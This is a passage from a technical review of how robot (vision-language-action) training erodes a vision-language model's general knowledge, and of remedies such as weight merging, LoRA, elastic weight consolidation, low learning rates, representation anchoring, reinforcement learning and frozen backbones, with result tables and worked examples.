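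Kachaev and colleagues did include Prismatic in their comparison. They showed each model photographs of cups, bottles and knives, asked whether the object was there, and recorded the internal vector for the object's name. They then plotted the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. The three kinds of object formed separate clusters for Prismatic and Qwen2.5-VL but overlapped heavily for OpenVLA. They call this overlap a collapse of representations. They caution that the plots are "illustrative only" because t-SNE distorts larger distances, and they base their quantitative conclusions on linear probes.

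A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a frozen model's internal activity, here to predict which of 100 kinds of object a photograph shows. Guessing would score 1%. The probe reached 79.9% on the released OpenVLA and 77.5% after further robot fine-tuning, so most of the information about objects was still there and easy to extract. The comparison doesn't include a probe on Prismatic, which would have shown how much the original robot training removed. Because the probe learns the categories from its own labelled photographs, its success shows that the model's activity differs between a cup and a knife, but not that the model still connects that difference with the words.

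*VL-Think*, a set of tasks in the same paper, tests that connection through movement. A simulated robot arm has to put a carrot on the board that matches an instruction, such as the board with the yield sign. The carrot is always placed where the arm can grasp it, to minimize failures caused by poor motor control. The VLMs are given the same scene as a still image and asked whether the named board is there and whether it is on the left, in the centre or on the right. The last column of the table is explained below.

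| Boards show | Prismatic | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 69 | 69 | 82 |
| Shapes | 59 | 40 | 48 |
| Odd or even numbers | 45 | 43 | 42 |
| Weather symbols | 62 | 32 | 27 |
| Public information signs | 62 | 24 | 30 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 29 | 28 |
| Arrows | 47 | 26 | 24 |
| Laundry symbols | 37 | 30 | 29 |

There are three possible positions, so there are probably three boards, and guessing would score about 33%. OpenVLA scores at or below that level on arrows and on all four kinds of symbol and sign. It scores the same as Prismatic on colour, probably because robot instructions often mention colours and hardly ever mention laundry symbols. Kachaev and colleagues propose that robot training erodes the knowledge it doesn't use. The laundry result is weak evidence for this, since Prismatic itself scored barely above guessing.

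The last column comes from an attempted repair, in which Kachaev and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA with an extra loss that kept the image features in its middle layers close to those of C-RADIOv3, a frozen vision model. The probe's accuracy on photographs rose to 82.1%, above the released OpenVLA. Scores also improved for colours and shapes, but not for traffic signs, arrows or weather symbols. Better image features weren't enough to restore the model's knowledge of what signs mean, so the problem probably lies in later processing, where the model connects an image with a name or a name with a movement. The repair was light, though, using LoRA and 1,400 demonstrations that contained no signs.

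The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. In the conference version of their paper, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 48% on weather symbols, down from 70% in the earlier version, and 42% on traffic signs, down from 61%. The scores for Prismatic and OpenVLA are unchanged. If test conditions can move a VLM's score by around 20 points, the 19-point gap between Prismatic and OpenVLA on traffic signs is only moderately strong evidence, especially as Prismatic answered in text and OpenVLA by moving a carrot.

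### Answering with a cube

A later paper by Kachaev and a larger team, *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, applies the approach at a larger scale. In its test, Act2Answer, a simulated robot places a cube on one of two pictures in response to an instruction such as "Put the cube on dryer grass". The team adapted 1,720 questions in 12 categories from existing VLM tests. Each question runs twice, with the pictures swapped, so that a robot can't score well by always choosing the same side.

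Swapping was essential because InternVLA-M1 placed the cube correctly on 87% of traffic-sign questions in one arrangement and 20% in the other. Its average of 53% comes from a strong bias toward one side.

Guessing scores 50%. Most categories have 300 trials, so a score within 5.7 points of 50% is consistent with guessing, or within about 8 points if the two versions of a question count as one trial. The table shows five of the seven VLAs and, for comparison, Prismatic, which answered in text.

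| Category | Prismatic (text) | OpenVLA | π0 | InternVLA-M1 | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96 | 89 | 86 | 90 | 91 | 89 |
| Shape | 85 | 64 | 49 | 66 | 82 | 81 |
| Emotion | 82 | 48 | 51 | 53 | 63 | 72 |
| Attribute | 59 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 52 | 63 |
| State | 61 | 49 | 48 | 53 | 50 | 59 |
| Symmetry | 67 | 45 | 46 | 43 | 58 | 37 |
| Counting | 52 | 48 | 50 | 48 | 48 | 51 |
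| Time | 96 | 49 | 48 | 49 | 52 | 77 |
| Public signs | 75 | 49 | 46 | 54 | 64 | 88 |
| Traffic signs | 76 | 46 | 48 | 53 | 57 | 80 |
| Celebrities | 99 | 50 | 38 | 52 | 68 | 94 |
| Living things | 82 | 52 | 45 | 58 | 56 | 77 |

All five robot models can pick the right colour, and all but π0 can pick the right shape. On everything else, OpenVLA and π0 score near or below chance. Guessing between two pictures would give about 50%, so π0's 38% on celebrities probably means that some cubes landed on neither picture.

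Magma, a Microsoft model trained on a mix of robot data and image-and-text data, is the clear exception. It recognizes celebrities and traffic signs, and it can usually read a clock. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, another co-trained model, is above chance on emotions, celebrities and public signs. Kachaev and colleagues conclude that continued training on ordinary data is associated with actions that reflect more knowledge. But InternVLA-M1, which also had such training, is at chance in most categories. The seven models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the cause.

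Xiaomi-Robotics-0 provides evidence that a robot can fail to use knowledge its model still has. Its developers found that after pre-training, the VLM scored only slightly below Qwen3-VL-4B on most general tests. When controlling a robot, the model scores 52% on clock reading, while a slightly larger Qwen3 model scores 98% in text. If the released checkpoint resembles the one its developers tested, training preserved the knowledge needed to answer in text but didn't teach the model to use it when controlling the robot.

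Two features of the comparison inflate the apparent loss. The first is the wording of the prompt. Kachaev and colleagues asked the VLMs whether they could see an object and on which side, but told the robots to put a cube on it. When they gave the VLMs the robots' instruction instead, Qwen3-8B fell from 86% to 55% on emotions, and Qwen2.5-7B from 100% to 73% on celebrities. Most other VLMs lost less, but these two had no robot training, so the change in wording alone can reproduce a large part of some gaps.

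The second is that an original model can fail the test itself. PaliGemma, the VLM behind π0, scored between 47% and 53% in every category, including 47% on colour, where π0 scored 86%. It is more likely that PaliGemma doesn't respond properly to a prompt that asks for a letter than that robot training taught π0 colours. Its developers intended it as a base for further tuning, and it can answer questions about pictures, since it scored 53.8% on VQAv2 in Aissi and colleagues' tests. Act2Answer therefore can't show how much π0 lost, because there is no usable baseline.

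### Reading the answer from the layers

A robot that places its cube at random may still represent the right answer internally. To test this, Kachaev and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each layer of six robot models to predict which side held the correct picture. They probed both the VLM and the part that produces actions, and for models that generate a movement in several flow-matching steps, they probed every step. The analysis covered the attribute, state, emotion and counting categories.

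They then compared the best VLM layer with the best action layer, after subtracting the 50% that guessing would score:

ratio = (best action layer − 50) / (best VLM layer − 50)

For π0, the best VLM layer reached 65.0% and the best action layer 55.4%, or 15.0 and 5.4 points above 50%. The ratio of 5.4 to 15.0 is 0.36, so about a third of the signal in the VLM reaches the action expert.

| Robot model | Best VLM layer | Best action layer | Ratio |
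|---|---|---|---|
| Magma | 75.2 | 72.6 | 0.87 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 68.0 | 65.0 | 0.82 |
| SpatialVLA | 65.7 | 62.6 | 0.78 |
| OpenVLA | 68.7 | 64.6 | 0.77 |
| SmolVLA | 63.2 | 57.7 | 0.58 |
| π0 | 65.0 | 55.4 | 0.36 |

(Most of the published ratios differ slightly from what the two columns give, probably because Kachaev and colleagues averaged over categories after dividing.)

This ratio, called retention, compares two parts of the same robot model, so it doesn't measure how much the robot model kept from the original model. π0 could have a ratio of 1 and still have lost nearly all of the original model's abilities, as long as the little that remained reached the action expert.

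OpenVLA gives the strongest sign that some knowledge is out of reach rather than erased. On these four categories it placed the cube correctly 49% of the time on average, yet a probe on one of its middle layers identified the correct side 68.7% of the time. The model therefore had information about the answer that didn't control the arm. In most models this signal peaked in the middle layers and faded towards the output, which suggests that the later layers had specialized in movement.

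The probes still can't show how much of the knowledge survived. Kachaev and colleagues didn't probe the original models, and a probe on Prismatic might reach 70% or 95%. Each probe also learns from the correct answers. If many questions in a category ask for the more smiling face, a probe could learn to detect smiles from image features that have no connection to the word. Picking the best of many layers also inflates the result. A probe that performs at chance has a standard error of 2.9 points over 300 trials, and the best of 20 independent probes like it would average about 55.4%. π0's best action layer also scored 55.4%, so the action expert may contain no usable trace of the answer.

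### Merging the original weights back in

Instead of searching the robot model for its old abilities, Aissi and colleagues put them back. Their method needs the original model and the robot model, but no further training of either. For each layer, they subtract the original weights from the robot weights, which leaves the change that robot training made. They split this change into a sum of simple patterns by singular value decomposition, a standard technique that orders the patterns from largest to smallest. The merged layer is

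merged = original + α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + α₃P₃ + …

where each P is one pattern of change and each α is a number between 0 and 1. If every α is 0 the result is the original model, and if every α is 1 it's the robot model.

A layer with two independent weights shows why separate coefficients matter. Suppose the original weights are 2 and 2 and the robot weights are 5 and 3, so the changes are 3 and 1. If language needs the first weight to be 2 and the robot needs the second to be 3, scaling the changes by α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 gives 2 and 3, which satisfies both. Averaging the two models gives 3.5 and 2.5, which satisfies neither.

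Aissi and colleagues learned the coefficients by gradient descent from 5,000 images captioned by PaliGemma and 5,000 movements from the robot model, both based on LIBERO scenes. The objective rewards correct captions and movements and penalizes departures from either source model's predictions. They learned about 380,000 coefficients for a model of 3 billion weights, which took about three hours on one GPU.

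In the table, the LIBERO column averages the success rates on three sets of manipulation tasks.

| Model | VQAv2 | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma (original) | 53.8 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 91 |
| π0.5, one learned coefficient per layer | 38.2 | 4 |
| π0.5, merged by pattern | 48.7 | 90 |
| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 80 |
| π0-FAST, plain average with PaliGemma | 21.7 | 0 |
| π0-FAST, merged by pattern | 28.9 | 71 |

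The merged π0.5 recovered 91% of PaliGemma's VQAv2 score and lost about one point of robot success, which is within the noise. Averaging the weights destroyed robot control and restored less than half of the question-answering performance. Even learning a separate coefficient for each layer left almost no control. Merging worked less well for π0-FAST, which outputs movements as tokens. Aissi and colleagues suggest that its language and actions are harder to separate because they share a vocabulary.

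Recovery was less complete on questions about robot scenes. On the state of objects, π0.5 scored 8.8% before merging and 32.3% after, compared with 44.4% for PaliGemma. Its score rose from 0% to 17.3% on spatial questions, where PaliGemma scored 21.7%, and from 0% to 19.5% on recognizing attributes, where PaliGemma scored 32.4%. Control also declined more on harder tasks. On three tasks from RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator, average success fell from 51% to 45%.

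For π0.5, the coefficients averaged zero for the 200 largest patterns in each layer and rose to about 0.8 for much smaller ones. The merged model therefore discarded the largest changes from robot training and kept many of the small ones, yet it could still control the robot. Palit and colleagues found something similar in a pretrained language model, where removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. Damage concentrated in a few large directions is what one would expect if training had mostly made the old knowledge inaccessible rather than scrambled it piece by piece.

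The merging result can't confirm this, because the merged model contains PaliGemma's weights. Every pattern with a coefficient of zero returns to its original setting, which restores any knowledge that depended on it. The method would restore the abilities just as well if robot training had permanently erased them from π0.5.

Merging does prove that the two skills can coexist. With some setting of the same 3 billion weights, one model can answer questions about photographs nearly as well as PaliGemma and handle LIBERO objects about as well as π0.5. Limited capacity therefore can't be why π0.5 lost its language ability. Ordinary robot training ended at a different setting, as it did in the invented model with two weights.

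For a developer who still has the original checkpoint, the repair is equally useful whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. But it requires both models to share an architecture, and Aissi and colleagues have tested it only in simulation, on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

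## Does limiting how far the weights can move protect the model?

Aissi and colleagues merged PaliGemma back into π0.5, which undid the largest changes from robot training, and the resulting model could still control a robot. Many of those changes were apparently unnecessary, so developers might do better to prevent them during training than to reverse them afterwards.

Several methods attempt this, and they share an assumption. The original model does well on general tests, so a model that stays close to it should do well too. Some methods restrict the weights, and others restrict the model's internal activity or its outputs. If the original weights w* sit at the bottom of the old loss L, then for a small change d

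L(w* + d) ≈ L(w*) + ½ dᵀHd

where H is the matrix of curvatures of L. Halving every change therefore cuts the damage to a quarter.

The direction in which the weights move matters as well as the distance. In the two-weight example, whose old loss is (a + b − 2)², action-only training moved a from 1 to 3 and left b at 1.1, which raised the old loss to 4.41. Moving to a = 3, b = −1 instead would bring the old loss to zero, but the distance from the start would be 2.9 rather than 2. A method that limits only the distance, with a limit between 2 and 2.9, would therefore allow the harmful move and rule out the harmless one.

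### LoRA

LoRA restricts the directions in which a layer can change. If W* is the layer's original weight matrix, the adapted layer is

W = W* + BA

Training does not change W* and updates only B and A, which are long, narrow matrices. A layer that turns 4,000 numbers into 4,000 others has 16 million weights. At rank 16, B is 4,000 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,000, so training adjusts 128,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

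Suppose LoRA updates a layer with two inputs and two outputs, using the column B = (3, 1) and the row A = (1, 0). Their product adds (3, 1) to the output when the input is (1, 0) and nothing when the input is (0, 1). Training could turn the 3 into 300, because LoRA limits the number of independent input directions that the update affects, but not the size of its effect. If charts and robot scenes activate the same directions, robot training can still damage chart reading.

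Hancock and colleagues' method, VLM2VLA, fine-tunes Gemma-3-12B with rank-16 LoRA and mixes in no general image-and-text data. Its training data comes from the part of BridgeData V2 that has written instructions. Google's Gemini split each recording into steps and, for each step, wrote a subtask, such as grasping a lid's handle, and a short plan in words. The labelling cost about $900. Movements are written as lists of ordinary numbers. For example, [-0.018, -0.006, 0.022, 1.0] means 1.8 cm back, 0.6 cm right and 2.2 cm up with the gripper open.

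They chose this format because Gemma already assigned such text a much higher probability than rare tokens. A token with probability 0.0001 produces a loss of 9.2 and changes the weights more than a token with probability 0.5, which produces a loss of 0.7.

The control experiment is better evidence that LoRA protects the model than that the action format does. An otherwise identical model that wrote its movements in rare tokens instead of digits did no worse on MMMU, and results on the other tests were similar.

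| Test | Gemma-3-12B | VLM2VLA, digits | VLM2VLA, rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 46.0 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
| MMStar | 46.3 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| MME (out of 2,800) | 1182.3 | 1391.7 | 1082.2 |
| OCRBench | 75.0 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| MMBench, English | 76.9 | 68.5 | 70.9 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 74.7 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| TextVQA | 68.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| DocVQA | 80.6 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| InfoVQA | 50.4 | 46.2 | 44.8 |
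| AI2D | 78.5 | 74.0 | 74.1 |
| ChartQA | 55.1 | 58.3 | 41.8 |
| RealWorldQA | 50.6 | 43.3 | 44.5 |

The version with digits kept more than 85% of Gemma's score on every test. It did worst on OCRBench, at just over 85%, and RealWorldQA, at 86%. Both versions kept an average of 92% on the ten tests other than ChartQA and MME, which is erratic.

ChartQA is the exception. The twin with rare tokens lost 13 points there, while the version with digits gained 3. Many ChartQA answers are numbers, and the twin was trained to write numbers without digits, which may have affected its chart answers. These results suggest that training with digits protects a narrow skill that training with rare tokens would damage.

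Hancock and colleagues conclude that LoRA provides most of the protection. That is plausible, but they report no run that trained all of Gemma's weights on the same data. OpenVLA and ECoT, which collapsed, started from a smaller and weaker VLM. Both versions of VLM2VLA also trained on extra questions about the robot's images, such as which direction the arm should move in. This training may have helped the model keep answering questions, much as co-training does.

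### What VLM2VLA could do with a robot

The robot tests used a small arm in a toy kitchen, with 30 attempts per task. OpenVLA did best at picking up a carrot and at putting it on a plate, probably because it had trained on far more robot recordings. On a longer task, OpenVLA often put an eggplant in a pan but then failed to lift a toy fish. VLM2VLA completed both steps more often. It also picked up the carrot when the instruction was in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi, although its robot data contained none of these languages. Its written plans sometimes included "gajar", the Hindi word for carrot.

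The hardest instruction was to pick up the item above Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon character who didn't appear in the robot data. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of attempts and its twin with rare tokens in 30%, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors. In *From Vision-Language Models to Robot Control*, Hancock reports near-zero success for the other models. The scoring rules suggest that the right item was always either a carrot or an eggplant. If so, a robot that chose at random and never dropped anything would succeed in 50% of attempts, so the 60% is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks.

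The twin models had nearly equal general scores, so retention can't explain the gap between them. Writing movements in ordinary text may make it easier for the model to connect its knowledge to the arm's movements. The comparison with OpenVLA and ECoT is less clean because VLM2VLA had help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked the scene after every step and decided whether the robot should try again.

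VLM2VLA's slowness limits what it can do. The median cycle took 6.1 seconds, the mean was 10.5, and the slowest took 48.8. About one cycle in ten had to restart because the model's output was badly formatted. The commands cover only movement along three axes and the gripper, so the robot can't turn its hand to pour from a jug. Hancock and colleagues tested only one type of robot.

### When LoRA fails

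LoRA gave almost no protection in an experiment by Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), reported in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*. They used rank-64 LoRA to fine-tune a VLM whose language model has half a billion parameters. The training data were LIBERO demonstrations, and a separate module output continuous movements. Within 10,000 steps the model lost 94% of its accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about objects in photographs, their attributes and their positions.

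The limit was much looser than Hancock and colleagues'. Each layer's internal vectors have 896 entries, so a square layer has about 803,000 weights. Its adapter has 115,000, or 14% as many. The learning rate was also four times higher, and the model was much smaller. The training targets differed too, because the robot loss did not train this model to produce text.

The loss was more than a change in reply format. Dalal and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on text with the original model's, using a similarity score that is 1 when the two have the same geometry. The score fell to 0.34 in the last layer. Together, the two experiments suggest that LoRA can protect a large VLM that trains gently on text, but does not guarantee retention by itself.

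### Penalizing changes to important weights

To apply elastic weight consolidation, Kirkpatrick and colleagues' penalty from 2017, the developer first estimates how much each weight matters to the old task. For weight i, the estimate is

Fᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ (∂Lⱼ/∂wᵢ)²

where Lⱼ is the old loss on example j and N is the number of examples. This is the average squared gradient, and it is large if small changes to the weight noticeably affect the old answers. Training on the new task then minimizes

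L_total = L_new + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

in which λ sets the strength of the penalty and wᵢ* is the original value of the weight.

In the two-weight example, both entries of the old gradient are 0.2 at the start, so F is 0.04 for each weight. With λ = 25, the penalty is (a − 1)² + (b − 1.1)². Training stops at a = 2, halfway to the action target, and leaves b at 1.1. The action loss is then 1 and the old loss is 1.21. The old loss is lower than after action-only training, but both losses are higher than at a = 3, b = −1. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for how a change in b would cancel the effect of a change in a on the old loss.

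In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried the penalty in an early form of embodied training. They trained four text-only language models, with between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, on records from VirtualHome, a simulated household. In some records, a search program found sequences of actions that achieved goals such as setting a table. In others, simulated characters wandered about moving objects at random. The team turned these records into text exercises in which the models wrote plans, named activities, counted objects and tracked where an object had been.

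Ordinary elastic weight consolidation triples the memory needed, because it stores the model in training, a frozen original and a value of F for every weight. Xiang and colleagues combined it with LoRA. They trained only B and A, at rank 8, and applied the penalty to the entries of BA, which are exactly the changes wᵢ − wᵢ*. Training the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J this way took under four hours on one consumer graphics card.

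General language ability was measured by perplexity on 5,000 samples from the Pile, a large text collection. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

| Model | Original | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.120 | 4.193 | 1.8% |
| GPT-J-6B | 3.443 | 3.537 | 2.7% |
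| OPT-13B | 4.077 | 4.358 | 6.9% |
| LLaMA-13B | 3.036 | 3.069 | 1.1% |

The models changed little on ordinary text and still learned the exercises. GPT-J's accuracy at counting objects, for example, rose from 30% to 67%. Xiang and colleagues also tested the methods separately on GPT-Neo. The weight penalty alone raised perplexity by 0.88, LoRA alone by 0.24, and the two together by 0.07. Combining LoRA with a penalty on changes to the output probabilities instead raised it the most, by 0.91. But GPT-Neo learned counting less well with LoRA and the weight penalty together, reaching 29% accuracy compared with 56% with the weight penalty alone.

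Perplexity is a narrow measure, because a model can predict ordinary text well and still fail at reasoning. Xiang and colleagues also report that, after embodied training, GPT-J matched or beat the original model on six tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. But the original scored 45% on the yes-or-no questions and 47% on another task with two possible answers. Guessing would score about 50%, so those two tasks can't reveal a loss of ability.

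The models also wrote English sentences, which are far closer to their original training data than motor commands are. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with real VLAs, the same kind of penalty barely slowed the forgetting of earlier robot tasks. None of these comparisons tested whether the penalty preserves a robot model's general abilities.

### Smaller steps

A low learning rate is the simplest way to keep weights near their starting point. In *Fine-Tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for about 80,000 steps to identify the object in ImageNet photographs from four options. Before this training, the model scored 80.1% on the task and averaged 61.8% on two general tests, MMMU and VMCBench. Every run in the table used Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

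| Part trained | Learning rate | Accuracy on ImageNet | Change on general tests, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, all weights | 10⁻⁵ | 91.6 | −33.6 |
| Language model, all weights | 10⁻⁶ | 91.4 | −1.5 |
| Language model, LoRA | 10⁻⁴ | 91.1 | −3.0 |
| Image encoder | 10⁻⁶ | 91.0 | +0.5 |
| Projector between the two | 10⁻⁶ | 86.9 | +0.1 |

At the higher learning rate, the model's score on the general tests fell to about 28%, close to guessing. Cutting the rate by a factor of ten prevented nearly all of this damage and lowered the score on the trained task by only 0.2 points. The low rate also worked on microscope images of blood cells, where accuracy rose from 18% to 84% and the general score fell by less than a point.

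Li and colleagues found one kind of forgetting that training at the low rate didn't prevent. When the model saw familiar kinds of photograph but was asked a new question, such as where the animal in the picture lives, accuracy fell from 53.4% to 43.0%. (Their summary table gives a gain of 1.06 points here, but that number matches a different test, with a familiar question and new images.) They then replaced one wrong option with the name of the object. This lowered the score from 53% to 42% before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning it lowered the score from 43% to under 6%, far worse than guessing. The model had learned to name whatever was in the picture and ignore the question.

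Mixing in general instructions largely removed this habit. The broadest dataset worked best, even though its images weren't from ImageNet, and a mixture that was half general data lowered the score on the original task by only about one point. Adding more flower-naming questions barely helped. Similarly, in the co-training experiments on robots, broad mixtures seem to protect the model more than narrow ones.

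Li and colleagues' study involved no robots. They trained their model on a form of VQA in which it picked an option letter, as MMMU and VMCBench require, whereas a VLA learns to produce movements. The low learning rate also reduces task performance more in robotics. When Dalal and colleagues cut their learning rate by a factor of ten, robot success fell from 85.1% to 71.3% on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered lighting, camera angles and layouts. They trained for a fixed 10,000 steps, so a longer run might have closed the gap.

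### Holding the model's activity in place

Dalal and colleagues' own method, representation anchoring, restricts what the network computes. A frozen copy of the original VLM processes the same robot images and instructions as the model in training. The extra loss is the average squared difference between their internal vectors:

L_anchor = average over layers, tokens and entries of (h_trained − h_original)²

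The total loss is the action loss plus 0.05 times this term. The model's weights can move any distance as long as the vectors stay where they were.

The two-weight example shows why anchoring activity can work better than penalizing changes to the weights. The old task depends only on the sum a + b, so suppose that this sum is the model's internal activity and starts at 2.1. Training can move to a = 3, b = −0.9 without changing the sum, so it incurs no anchoring penalty. The action loss is then zero, and the old loss is still 0.01. A real network has no guarantee of keeping its old abilities, because the method anchors its activity on robot scenes and the general tests use other images.

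The full method adds a second loss, which trains the model to name the direction of each movement with one of six words, such as "left" or "up". With both losses, the model kept about 65% of its original GQA accuracy, compared with 6% after ordinary training. Dalal and colleagues don't report a GQA score for anchoring alone, so the second loss may account for some of the gain.

Anchoring was also compared with simpler ways of limiting changes to the weights. LIBERO-PRO tests the robot with reworded instructions, swapped objects and swapped positions. All scores are average success rates.

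| Method | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, LoRA at rank 64 | 61.0 | 85.1 |
| Rank 32 | 60.0 | 80.4 |
| Learning rate cut tenfold | 55.8 | 71.3 |
| Weights blended with 10% of the original | 61.8 | 85.0 |
| Weights blended with 25% of the original | 59.0 | 82.5 |
| Penalty on the size of the LoRA weights | 62.4 | 85.6 |
| Anchoring | 68.1 | 87.3 |
| Anchoring and direction words | 71.9 | 90.3 |

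Most of the simple limits left robot performance unchanged or made it worse, as one would expect if they block useful changes along with harmful ones, but anchoring improved it. Success rates for ordinary training and for the full method varied by less than a point across five training runs with different random seeds, so the gains are unlikely to be luck. Dalal and colleagues measured only robot success for the simple limits, so the table doesn't show which of them preserved general abilities.

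Anchoring makes each training step 28% slower and needs 0.7 GB of extra memory for the frozen copy. But anchoring needs no general data, so a team that can't reproduce a VLM's original training mixture can still use it.

*MAPS* (2025) restricts weight changes tightly in the early vision layers and more loosely in the language layers, on the reasoning that robot training is especially harmful to vision. An earlier project, ReVLA, had found that the image encoder in a robot model lost much of the detail needed to judge depth. In Dalal and colleagues' tests, MAPS scored 64.9% on LIBERO-PRO and 86.3% on LIBERO-Plus, better than ordinary training but below anchoring. These scores also measure robot success, not general ability.

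### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

RL probably moves a model's weights less than SFT does, because it reinforces the model's own successful attempts instead of training it on outputs that somebody else wrote.

Suppose a model approaches a task in four ways. It uses approach P half the time and fails. Q, R and S all succeed, and it uses them 40%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the time. RL that simply removes the failures doubles the other three, to 80%, 19.8% and 0.2%. A human demonstrator who always uses S would pull the model from 0.1% to 100%. The standard measure of the distance between the new probabilities p and the old ones q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

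KL = Σ p log(p / q)

which is 0.7 for the RL result and 6.9 for the copy of the demonstrator. Both models now succeed every time.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that this distance, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. In a toy problem about odd and even handwritten digits, RL and SFT fell on the same curve. SFT on outputs copied from an RL-trained model forgot no more than RL did, so the amount of forgetting depended on the training outputs rather than the algorithm. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an R² of 0.96 for the relationship, meaning that the distance accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

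The relationship was much weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which used language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The correlation across all models, methods and datasets was 0.52, an R² of about 0.27. The paper did confirm that SFT on text from an RL run causes less forgetting. Training on text like the model's own output therefore seems to reduce forgetting, even if KL divergence doesn't reliably predict by how much.

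Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, either by SFT on a stronger model's solutions or by RL with a reward for correct answers. One SFT version learned from solutions written with a long reasoning stage, and the other from solutions written without one.

| Test | Original | SFT, with reasoning | SFT, without reasoning | RL |
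|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Average of four tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The RL model improved on every test in the table, while both SFT models lost about 27 points at following instructions. The RL model's outputs also stayed closer to the original model's. Huan and colleagues also report that RL disturbed internal activity less, but on the tests that need little reasoning, their measure of disturbance was 36.9 for RL and 38.2 for SFT with reasoning. That difference is too small to explain a 32-point gap in scores.

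VLMs show a similar pattern. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* compares SFT with GRPO, a form of RL that scores several attempts at the same problem against each other. When Qwen2.5-VL was trained to classify small photographs, GRPO caused little forgetting at any setting, whereas SFT caused severe forgetting at high learning rates. In a separate test on spatial reasoning, the SFT model's image encoder stayed worse than the original even after retraining, but the GRPO model's encoder did not, which suggests that SFT did lasting damage. Li and colleagues found that SFT also causes little forgetting at a low enough learning rate, so part of RL's advantage is that it is less sensitive to training settings.

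None of these comparisons between RL and SFT involved training a model to act in an environment. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained VLAs on a series of robot tasks. The VLAs largely retained their earlier tasks when training combined RL, a large pretrained model and LoRA, but removing any one of the three brought back catastrophic forgetting. This was forgetting of robot tasks, though, not of mathematics or chart reading.

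RL also has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. Tang and colleagues' model could begin with RL because it already completed 1.6% of its tasks. A model that outputs continuous movements through an untrained action expert would probably succeed too rarely to learn this way, so its developers would have to start with SFT and accept whatever forgetting it causes. RL afterwards may not reverse that forgetting. In SIMA 2, the average general loss was about the same before and after the RL stage.

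## Does separating the action module from the language model protect it?

An untrained action expert makes RL hard to start and can damage the VLM during SFT. The expert takes the VLM's internal vectors as input at each layer, so the error in its movements depends on the VLM's weights as well as its own, and ordinary training changes both. Developers have tried several ways to keep the expert's errors from changing the VLM's weights.

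### How a new expert can do harm

The gradient that reaches the VLM is the action expert's error multiplied by the expert's weights. Those weights are random when training begins, so the gradient carries little information about how the VLM should change.

Suppose the VLM produces a single internal number h, equal to 1, which it also uses to read charts. The expert multiplies h by its only weight, u, and the correct movement is 1. If u were 1, the prediction would be correct and h would not need to change. But u starts at a random value, say −0.5. The prediction is then −0.5 and the loss is (uh − 1)², so the gradient for h is 2 × (−1.5) × (−0.5) = 1.5. With a step size of 0.1, training lowers h to 0.85 and then to 0.80, only because u has the wrong sign. Once u turns positive, h rises again and settles near 1.15, with u near 0.87. The movement is now correct, but h is 15% above the value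 that chart reading depends on.

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes π0's tendency to ignore instructions to this kind of interference. When told to put a spoon in a bin, π0 grasped a piece of rubbish instead. The evidence is indirect, because the paper compares how the robots behaved and doesn't measure the gradients. In one comparison that fits the explanation well, a design called Transfusion followed instructions better than π0. Transfusion processes movements with the VLM's own weights and adds only thin layers to convert movements into and out of the VLM's format, while π0's expert adds 300 million untrained weights.

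### Freezing the VLM

The simplest way to protect the VLM is to freeze it and train only the action module. A frozen VLM gives the same answers as the original, so retention is 100% by construction.

The drawback is worse robot control. In *UAM*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained two VLMs for 10,000 steps on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, without any image-question data. They used either a small output head of 10 million weights, which reads the VLM's final output, or a much larger action expert connected to every layer, as in π0. The general score averages MMMU, MMBench and MME, with MME rescaled to a percentage.

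| VLM | Action module | VLM weights | Control | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | small head | frozen | 30.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | small head | trained | 71.1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | action expert | trained | 66.0 | 37.9 |
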